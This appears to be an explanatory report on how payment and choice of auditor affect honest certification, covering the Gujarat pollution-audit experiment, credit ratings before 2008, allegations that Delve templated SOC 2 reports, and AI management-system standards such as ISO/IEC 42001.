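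Such checks can still fail. In 2011 attackers obtained fraudulent certificates for domains including google.com. The industry responded with public logs of new certificates, which Chrome has required issuers to use since April 2018. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, so they don't have to trust that issuers have been careful.

Charging for a credential therefore matters less when it makes a narrow claim that a machine can test. But users must then know which domain belongs to the company they want. The PKI Consortium objected that people struggle to read web addresses, and the Chrome team's research supports this. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google.

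## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment and credit ratings

Let's Encrypt can automate its check because a random code is either on a website or not. Most quality credentials depend on people who visit a factory or read a company's accounts, judge what they find and report it. The credential means little if the issuer earns more by passing its clients than by reporting truthfully on them, even if the prescribed check is thorough.

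Many auditors face this temptation because the companies they audit choose and pay them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment that removed much of the temptation from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm that the regulator had certified. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes.

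The system had safeguards against the conflict of interest. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the prices suggested the same. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors charging the lower price were presumably not taking all the measurements, and many plants seem to have been paying for a pass.

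The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
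- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

### False reports under both systems

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of those plants, without warning the plants' auditors, to measure honesty under the ordinary system. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors had. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but chance should produce errors in both directions.

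Most of the errors made plants look cleaner than they were. Auditors reported that 7% of ordinary plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously good. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a sample.

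The following table covers all pollutants. Its figures are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

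The reform cut the gap between auditors and back-checks from 29 percentage points to 5, a reduction of about 80%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a compliant report should have raised the regulator's confidence that a reading was within the limit. The estimate assumes that auditors never reported a good reading as a violation. Under the ordinary system, they then passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A compliant report should have raised confidence only from 56% to 66%. Under the reformed system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, so the ratio was about 7 and confidence should have risen from 62% to 92%. If auditors also reported some good readings as violations, both ratios were lower.

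Advance notice of audits can't explain why the gap between auditors' readings and those from surprise back-checks shrank. Plants that knew when their auditors would come could have run their filters properly just for the visit, which would make even an honest auditor's readings lower than a back-check's. But plants under both systems knew the dates, and those with an honest auditor had more reason to clean up for the day.

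The reform worked by changing how auditors reported, not by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reform than at ordinary ones. The evidence is weaker when the comparison also uses the back-checks, because fewer plants had them, and the estimated improvement is then smaller and not statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that whether the same issuer is truthful can depend on who hires it and who checks its work.

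### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small reduction in air pollution could have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones and remained over the limit. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since an honest report changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded ten times the limit.

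The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

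### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor on a generous flat fee could skip the sampling or take a bribe. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling can't afford to do it, even if a regulator assigned the job.

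The accuracy bonuses began a year later, and reported pollution at reformed plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants. If the bonuses caused the increase, auditors had still been under-reporting despite assigned clients, flat pay and a one-in-five chance of a back-check. But every reformed plant's auditor became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so attributing the increase to the bonuses relies on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

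Tentative evidence also suggests that the back-checks improved accuracy. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at ordinary plants, where they had not expected back-checks.

Auditors under the reformed system earned nearly twice the usual fee. Extra income alone can't explain their honesty, because firms that worked under both systems had that income during both kinds of audit. But the higher fee may have given them more to lose if the regulator struck them off. The money in the pool was raised for the study and didn't come from the plants. A permanent scheme would need public money or a levy on plants, and the experiment didn't test either.

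### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

Even a certifier that nobody can bribe may profit from telling readers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

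*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through an extreme version of this result. To simplify, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A certifier offers every applicant the same certificate, without a test, for just under 0.5. If buyers assume that only a worthless product would lack a certificate, nearly every seller pays for one. Certified products are then of average quality and sell for 0.5, almost all of which goes to the certifier. As with Spence's uninformative job requirement, buyers learn almost nothing, but their beliefs are correct, so nobody has a reason to act differently.

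Such a certifier is at least hard to corrupt. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But its certificate also gives them no reason to improve their products.

Celik and Strausz also consider sellers who know only part of the truth about their own products. They find that a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they already know, but limits the testing that would discover more, even when testing is free. It limits testing because an informative test is worth most to a strong seller, who is likely to do well on it. If the certifier offered informative tests to weak sellers at a price they would pay, strong sellers would take the same contract unless the certifier offered them a better deal. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) use a different model in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* and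 also find that a monopoly certifier tests less in order to earn more, although it sets a higher standard.

In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. The model assumes certifiers follow their own published rules, but the auditors in Gujarat did not.

### What a dishonest certifier has to lose

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when a certifier will refuse bribes. Quality again lies between 0 and 1, and a new seller arrives each period. The certifier charges a fee of p, and an honest inspection costs it c.

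The better sellers apply for a certificate. A seller of quality q earns q − p with a certificate, or the average quality of uncertified products without one. For the seller who is indifferent between the two, that average is q/2, so q − p = q/2 and q = 2p. The certifier therefore serves a fraction 1 − 2p of sellers and expects a profit of (1 − 2p)(p − c) in each period.

Uncertified products have qualities between 0 and 2p and sell for their average, p. A seller with a worthless product could get 1 instead if the certifier falsely gave it the top grade, so that seller would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Buyers discover the lie once they use the product and never trust the certifier again. If the certifier values a bribe at its full amount, it stays honest when

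(δ / (1 − δ)) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ 1 − p,

where δ is how much it values next period's money relative to this period's. The left side is the value of its future honest business, and the right side is the largest bribe.

Suppose inspection is free. At a fee of 0.05, the certifier expects a profit of 0.045 per period and could get a bribe of 0.95, so it stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least 21 periods' profit today. At 0.25, the most profitable fee for a monopoly, the requirement falls to six periods' profit. Strausz shows that even the monopoly fee can be too low to keep a certifier honest, because a higher fee reduces the largest possible bribe. In this example, though, raising the fee to 0.29 only lowers the requirement from 6 to 5.8. Setting the fee well above the cost of inspection matters much more. The usual fee in Gujarat was below that cost, so an honest auditor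 had no future profits to protect.

If several certifiers share the market, each has less future business to lose. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly, whereas competition improved matters in Lizzeri's model. Strausz also questions the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. He argues that the law may give auditors less reason to stay honest because it reduces what they can earn from a client. But extra contracts can serve as bribes, and Strausz mentions the allegation that Enron rewarded its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with such contracts.

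Reputation protects readers in this model because they always discover a lie and because a certificate is worthless unless they believe it. Neither condition held in Gujarat. The regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review, and a plant had to file one to avoid the risk of closure, whether or not anybody believed it. An auditor could therefore gain more from a reputation for leniency than from one for accuracy. Still, in a companion article, the researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in this market.

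### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a bond is to default, and AAA is the best rating. Since the 1970s, the bond's seller, or issuer, has usually paid for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into complex securities and had them rated. The profits of Moody's, one of the three largest rating agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006. In a 2007 email, an analyst at a major agency wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". That year, the agencies began downgrading large numbers of these securities, including many they had rated AAA.

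According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), a seller could see the rating an agency proposed before deciding whether to have it published, and typically paid only if it was. This was a success fee, and a seller that disliked the rating was free to try another agency.

Such shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security is worth 100, and two agencies independently estimate its value at either 95 or 105, with equal probability. A seller who publishes only the higher estimate will publish 102.5 on average. If the security is harder to value and the estimates are 80 or 120, the average published figure rises to 110. Investors who know about the shopping can allow for it, but those who take ratings at face value will overpay.

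Skreta and Veldkamp argued that ratings inflation appeared when it did because securities had become more complex, which made honest estimates differ more and shopping for ratings more rewarding. Payment alone could not explain the timing, since sellers had paid for ratings for decades without obvious inflation.

Agencies may also inflate ratings deliberately. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency does so when the extra fees exceed the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when few defaults expose bad ratings and more investors are trusting. It is also more likely when the client is a large or regular customer. The agencies had such customers. In a sample of securities backed by risky mortgages, 12 banks arranged 80% of the deals. Adding a second agency often makes the market in the model less efficient, because it gives sellers another chance to shop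 for a favorable rating.

Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that helps isolate the effect of who pays. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but would not easily explain one that grew with the business at stake. The study did not cover the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

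In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single agency assessed complex securities of that kind. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that assigned them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. As in Gujarat, people at the same firm apparently reached different conclusions when their incentives differed.

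### The defence from reputation

Rating agencies' executives have long argued that they don't inflate ratings because investors would stop trusting them. Strausz's model supports the argument in principle, and the decades without obvious inflation suggest that this fear once restrained the agencies somewhat. Some of the later failures may also have been honest mistakes, so downgrades alone don't prove that an agency sold favorable ratings. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate the losses.

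But the agencies seemed to have everything that Strausz's model requires for honesty. Three firms dominated the market, and by 2008 Moody's operating margin had been above 50% for six years, so it had a lot to lose. If ratings inflation was as common as the studies suggest, the prospect of future profits was not enough to prevent it.

One likely reason is that investors punished bad ratings less readily than the buyers in the model do. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some pension fund managers had little reason to check ratings, because their pay barely depended on how the investments performed. Rules that allowed managers to buy only highly rated securities had a similar effect, because managers then needed the rating whether or not it was accurate, much as a plant in Gujarat needed its audit report.

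### Would upfront fees have helped?

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which sellers of complex securities would pay for the initial analysis upfront, whatever rating resulted. In this report's terms, that replaced a success fee with an examination fee.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, paying agencies upfront stops them from inflating ratings but does not stop sellers from shopping for ratings, since a seller can still keep a bad one unpublished. Stopping both would also require agencies to publish every rating that a seller pays for. Even then, an agency that has already been paid would have less reason to work carefully, so someone would have to supervise its methods. Bolton and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated dealings could restore an agency's incentive to please a client.

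*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a flat fee can make certificates less informative. Suppose half of all products are worth $100 and the rest are worth nothing. A certifier that can vary its fee could reveal each product's value and charge $100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one, earning $50 per seller on average. If it must charge every seller the same fee, it can still earn $50 per seller, but only if sellers of worthless products are also willing to pay. It therefore gives both kinds of product the same certificate, which sells for $50 and from which buyers learn nothing. The model assumes that certifiers never lie about their findings, so it does not rebut the case against success fees where certifiers might lie.

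### The fee, the result and the choice of auditor

The fee itself seems to do the least damage. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when their pay nearly doubled, and in Strausz's model a low fee makes a certifier easier to corrupt. A success fee is more dangerous because it rewards leniency.

The client's power to choose its auditor is probably even worse, because it gives even an auditor on a flat fee a reason to be lenient. Clients can also pick the most favourable of several honest opinions, and changing how an individual auditor is paid can't prevent that. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this ranking but can't confirm it, because the reform changed both how auditors were paid and who chose them.

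Stopping firms from choosing their auditors would not be enough, because an auditor with an assigned client and a flat fee has little reason to favour the client but can still save money by inventing the readings. Someone has to repeat a sample of the work, and the auditor has to lose something when the results don't match. This matters most when holders need to have a credential more than they need readers to believe it. For example, American business customers often require a software supplier to have a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's attestation about the supplier's security controls. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant.

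## Delve and SOC 2: security reports sold to AI start-ups

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps suppliers obtain SOC 2 reports. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused it of writing the accountants' conclusions in advance, which Delve denies.

### How an accountant produces the report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports, which date from 2011. The supplier describes its system and lists its controls, the specific measures it takes against security risks. One control might be to end employees' access to customer data on the day they leave. The supplier gives the accountant evidence for each control, such as access records. The accountant decides how to test the controls, tests them, records the results and writes an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type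 II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

In a SOC 2 report, the supplier describes its system, and the accountant writes the tests, the results and the opinion. Only a licensed accounting firm independent of the supplier may sign the report. The accountant's part makes the report worth having, because customers could get the supplier's description from its sales staff.

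Accountants never use the term "compliance" in SOC 2 examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. An accountant who finds that a control failed lists the failure as an exception, and the customer can judge how much it matters. But many customers ask only whether a supplier "has SOC 2".

### Why start-ups buy a report that few customers open

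During New York Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance company Scytale hired billboards and a truck with an LED screen to remind AI start-ups that they can lose deals if they lack a SOC 2 report, as Constantin (2026) describes in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*. Demand for these reports also spreads because a company that wants a clean one has to vet its suppliers and may ask them for reports too.

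Customers who demand a SOC 2 report don't necessarily read it. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that insist on a report and move on once they have it. If a purchasing manager's rules require a report, receiving one satisfies them, much as a AAA rating could satisfy a pension fund manager's rules.

Dozens of software vendors now serve start-ups that want a report quickly. Their tools can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves a lot of work. But most vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign reports, so some have built networks of accountants, often small firms, and send clients to them. In February 2026, a month before the allegations against Delve, the Journal of Accountancy quoted an auditor who complained that any five reports from such a source would be the same apart from the client's logo, though the article didn't name a vendor.

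### What the anonymous customers alleged

Two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Delve in 2023. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known programme that invests in and trains start-ups, and reached a valuation of $300 million. Delve promised that its AI would get companies through the process in days.

In December 2025 a few hundred Delve customers learned by email that a spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been open to the public. Several customers shared what they knew, and on 19 March 2026 they published their findings under the pseudonym DeepDelver. Their report, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), analysed 575 leaked files. Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports and the rest were forms for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

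DeepDelver searched the 494 reports for a particular sentence about security software and found it in 493. Two other sentences, one ungrammatical and one close to meaningless, appeared in 492 and 493 reports. The analysis is best known for a broader claim, repeated by Corporate Compliance Insights and others, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. All three sentences came from the system description, which the supplier is supposed to write. The shared sentences show that customers used a template, but not that nobody examined them.

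The accountants' part of the reports is more damaging. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and according to DeepDelver all of these contained the same tests and the same results. Each had a sentence explaining that the accountant couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Each also recorded that no customer had left and no key employee had changed roles during the period.

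If 90% of companies lost no customers in three months (an invented figure), the chance that 259 independent companies all lost none would be 0.9 to the power of 259, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99%, the chance would be only 7%. Unless the companies were extraordinarily alike, somebody wrote these results without looking at each one.

Some drafts contained test results and a favourable opinion before the customer had filled in its name, description or signature. Only one customer had replaced the template with a detailed description of its own, and its report still had the same tests and results as all the others.

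DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence for customers to accept, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a list of ten standard risks and a write-up of three imaginary security incidents. Delve allegedly marked required tasks as complete for employees who had done none of them.

Delve's customers could also publish a "trust page", a public list of a company's security measures. DeepDelver's author could publish one showing every measure in place before doing any work. The group compared 322 trust pages and found the same 51 measures on 321 of them. The author's company never had a penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into a system, but its page listed one.

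The author describes a sales call on which Delve asked for $15,000, then $13,000. Delve insisted that it would lose money on anything less, but dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go to a competitor. The offer also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone on the penetration test, the tester would have earned only $30 an hour. It is hard to see how that price could have paid for everything on offer, though a low price doesn't prove that an audit is bad, since software can save labour and a young company may sell at a loss to win customers.

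DeepDelver is an angry, anonymous source who admits adopting policies and board minutes that were false. But much of the evidence doesn't depend on DeepDelver's honesty, because DeepDelver published the leaked drafts and anyone can search them. The claims about what Delve and the auditors knew are inferences. In his commentary on the affair, *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but noted that he had not verified them.

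### Delve's answer

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies faking reports. It describes itself as a software company that helps customers organise evidence, and says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It says customers can use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It adds that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its templates, including the board minutes, are "starting points only" for customers to correct.

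The defence is reasonable for the system descriptions and policies. If a customer signs a template that it knows to be false, the customer bears much of the blame. The defence is less convincing for the test results. Delve says that customers edit a draft report and that auditors then test the controls, but it doesn't explain why drafts would contain results before the tests. The auditors might have replaced those results before signing. DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with its final report, found no difference except the auditor's signature, and says the same was true of the other customers' reports. An auditor's working papers, with dated evidence from each client, could settle whether the auditor tested the controls.

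Delve's founders later called the publication part of a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied internal data, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. If true, this would bear on DeepDelver's motives and methods, but the drafts could still be genuine even if they were stolen. Delve's chief executive had told customers in December that a document linking to draft audit reports had been publicly accessible.

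Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and promised clearer labels on its templates. It said it was removing audit firms "that don't meet our standards" from its network, and its chief executive apologised that the company "grew too fast", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. The apology and the removals are hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance that the audits were sound, though they do not amount to an admission of fraud.

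### What happened after the allegations

The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory of companies, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several prominent customers had announced they were moving to competitors. A Gazetteer SF reporter writing *Doomsday for Delve* contacted all 11 customers that DeepDelver had named, and none of the handful that replied stood by the company. These decisions show how quickly Delve lost its reputation, but they don't establish that the allegations are true, because an investor or customer may leave simply to protect its own name.

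The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve or any audit firm. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm inspects a selection of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now pick about five engagements and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. DeepDelver had compared the leaked drafts in much the same way.

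The AICPA is also revising the underlying standards. It issued its main draft in February, before the allegations, and had not issued a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

### Malware in LiteLLM

Soon after the allegations, one of Delve's customers, LiteLLM, suffered a serious attack. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source AI gateway, a program through which a company can send requests to many AI models. Reed (2026) recounts in *The Vercel Breach Wasn't About Vercel* that attackers planted malware in its code. Because other companies build LiteLLM into their own systems, the attack reportedly affected thousands of them.

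One was Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that the breach exposed personal data and that Meta paused its work with the company. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April. At least one suit also sues Delve and LiteLLM's maker and cites the whistleblower's claims, according to a Business Insider article on the site ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. That puts Delve's conduct before a court, but the complaint gives only the plaintiffs' account.

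LiteLLM's chief executive announced that the company would renew its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certificate through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and was looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The brief announcement mentions neither Delve nor the malware.

A sound SOC 2 report might not have prevented the attack. The accountant examines the system the supplier describes, which may be its hosted service and not the free package that others run on their own machines. The accountant also tests a sample of past events, so a company could follow its release procedure every time the accountant checks and still lose control of a password the following month. Because LiteLLM's package is free to download, many of its users may never have asked for a report.

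An honest examination could still have helped if the system description covered how LiteLLM published new versions. An accountant might then have found that too few people had to approve a release, or that too many had the credentials to publish one. Whether fixing such a weakness would have stopped these attackers depends on how they got in.

Another Delve customer, Context AI, had a security incident in April that led to a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* explains that the attacker used that access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account. Two incidents among the more than 1,700 customers Delve says it has are weak evidence of bad audits. If one company in a hundred has a notable breach each year,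 about 17 of them would have one even with perfect audits. Reporters were also looking for links to Delve. A fair test would compare the breach rate of Delve's customers with that of similar companies that used other vendors.

### What the money paid for

Delve's customers paid a fixed price. This was an examination fee if the auditors really tested the controls and customers owed the money even after a bad result. If DeepDelver is right, it was a badge subscription that looked like an examination fee. The contract and invoice could be the same in both cases, so a customer would notice the difference only in how much work the process involved.

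DeepDelver reports that Delve's process took about four hours, plus two hours for each employee, or about 24 hours for a company of ten. Doing it properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. In Spence's terms, the hours of proper work should separate careful companies from careless ones, because a careful company already makes backups and reviews who has access, so it has less left to do than a careless one starting from nothing. Ready-made evidence saves the careless company more work and removes most of its reason to improve its security or go without a report.

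The author also says that Delve boasted of never having failed an audit. That alone proves little, because good software should prepare companies well enough to pass. It is more informative to check whether companies that ought to fail also pass. By the author's account, their own company received a clean report even though it had no daily backups, no cybersecurity insurance and no real board meetings, and some of its laptops could not encrypt their disks.

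The auditors' incentives differed from those in an ordinary client-pays arrangement. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers had recently used one of two audit firms. If, hypothetically, a firm earns $1,000 per report and gets 500 clients a year through one vendor, failing a client could lose it $1,000 if only that client leaves, but $500,000 if the vendor sends its business elsewhere. The firm would then have more reason to please the vendor than any of the companies it audits.

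The Gujarat experiment showed that a middleman can assign auditors without causing harm. But the researchers there wanted accurate readings, whereas a compliance vendor attracts customers by promising speed and a good result.

The auditors' fees may also have been too low for real work. One of the firms quoted DeepDelver less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together. At $200 an hour, that would pay for fewer than ten hours of work on both.

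### Who could have noticed

The customers were best placed to know whether a board meeting had taken place. But they wanted the report, and questioning it would have delayed their sales. Some may have believed that Delve had found a faster way to do the work, especially if they had never been through an audit before. DeepDelver's author had doubts but dismissed them because Delve had well-known customers. Those customers may have reasoned the same way about one another.

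An auditor with hundreds of Delve clients would have seen the same board minutes hundreds of times. Even an audit firm that DeepDelver considers reputable allegedly left Delve's template description in a customer's report, though the firm wrote its own tests.

Business customers had more trouble spotting the copying, because suppliers share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers and a template looks plausible until a reader sees a second report. Large companies with many suppliers probably had two such reports, but different employees may have held them. DeepDelver's author lost several deals because some customers asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company had nothing genuine to send. The trust pages were public all along, so anyone could have compared them.

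Peer reviewers could also have compared reports, although an accounting firm generally chooses and pays its own reviewer. The AICPA partly addresses this with "enhanced oversight", in which an expert re-examines some of the reviewers' work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

### How honest holders lose

Some of Delve's customers presumably had good security, but if the allegations are right, their reports were the same as its other customers' and can't prove it. Companies that never dealt with Delve may also suffer, because their own customers can become suspicious of every SOC 2 report after hearing about the scandal.

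The table shows an invented market of 1,000 start-ups. Sound auditors have given reports to half of the careful companies and 5% of the careless ones that applied to them. A rubber-stamping auditor has given reports to another 200 companies without checking.

| Group | Careful | Careless | Share careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a sound auditor | 350 | 15 | 96% |
| Report from the rubber-stamper | 100 | 100 | 50% |
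| Any report | 450 | 115 | 80% |
| All start-ups | 700 | 300 | 70% |

A customer who knows that some reports are worthless, but not which ones, should be 80% confident that any given holder is careful. The 350 careful companies with sound reports then lose much of what they paid for. Once customers learn which issuer rubber-stamps its reports, confidence in those companies returns to 96%, but confidence in the 100 careful companies that used that issuer falls to 50%, which leaves them worse off than if they had never had a report.

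Customers can make that distinction only if they know whose work to distrust. A SOC 2 report carries the name of the accounting firm, but a reader may not know which vendor prepared the evidence. A reader who rejects every report that involved compliance software will also reject many good ones.

Companies that obtained their reports honestly must still spend staff time on a repeat audit, even if the auditor charges nothing. A new Type II report also requires months of real evidence, which a company may not have kept if its vendor never asked for it. Customers may doubt the repeat audit if Delve found the auditor. A company that moves to another vendor, as LiteLLM did, drops the discredited name but still pays for its own examination. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be liable.

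The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which could serve as a badge for accounting firms that audit properly. The badge could help customers tell these firms from those that rubber-stamp reports, provided that the AICPA examines firms' work before admitting them and expels any that stop doing the work properly.

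## Certificates for AI developers and products: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A SOC 2 report concerns a supplier's general controls, such as who can log in to its systems. It doesn't show whether the supplier's chatbot invents refund policies or leaks customers' data. Two newer quality credentials cover AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and AIUC-1 is a start-up's standard for individual AI agents. The company seeking either credential pays for the examination.

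### ISO/IEC 42001: a check on procedures

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so auditors examine how a company makes decisions about AI rather than what its models do. The company writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it, assesses risks, audits itself and has its managers review the results. If the company's rules require a safety review before each release, the auditor looks for records of those reviews but doesn't repeat them. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't involve testing any particular agent.

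A developer could therefore hold the certificate and still release a model that is easy to misuse, as long as it followed its own procedures. The certificate can still be informative, because a company that has to write down its risks is less likely to overlook them. How informative it is depends on whether auditors can tell a procedure the company uses from one it wrote only for the audit.

ISO writes the standard but leaves certification to certification bodies, which national accreditation bodies check. The American accreditor, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific rules for these auditors, followed only in July 2025. ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles AI. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and the suspension and withdrawal of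 certificates, according to a summary by iTeh, which sells standards.

NABCB, India's accreditor, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), on which a certification body explains how it meets each requirement and assessors record their findings. Such a review can catch an unqualified auditor, but advance approval did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Accreditors also watch some audits, though auditors who know they are being watched will be more careful than usual.

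When ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, the British standards body BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked companies selling AI audits. BSI sells audits too and gains if customers avoid unaccredited rivals, but the warning is reasonable because the words "ISO 42001 certified" on a website don't show whether an accredited body issued the certificate.

TrustAI Consulting's *AI Governance FAQ* estimates that a first audit costs $15,000 to $50,000 or more, and each yearly follow-up about 40% of that. It puts help with preparation at $50,000 to $200,000 or more, though TrustAI, as a consultancy, has an interest in that figure. The audit fee is an examination fee if the client owes it even after a bad result. But the client chooses its certification body, so a strict body risks losing the follow-up audits, which on these estimates are worth at least $6,000 a year.

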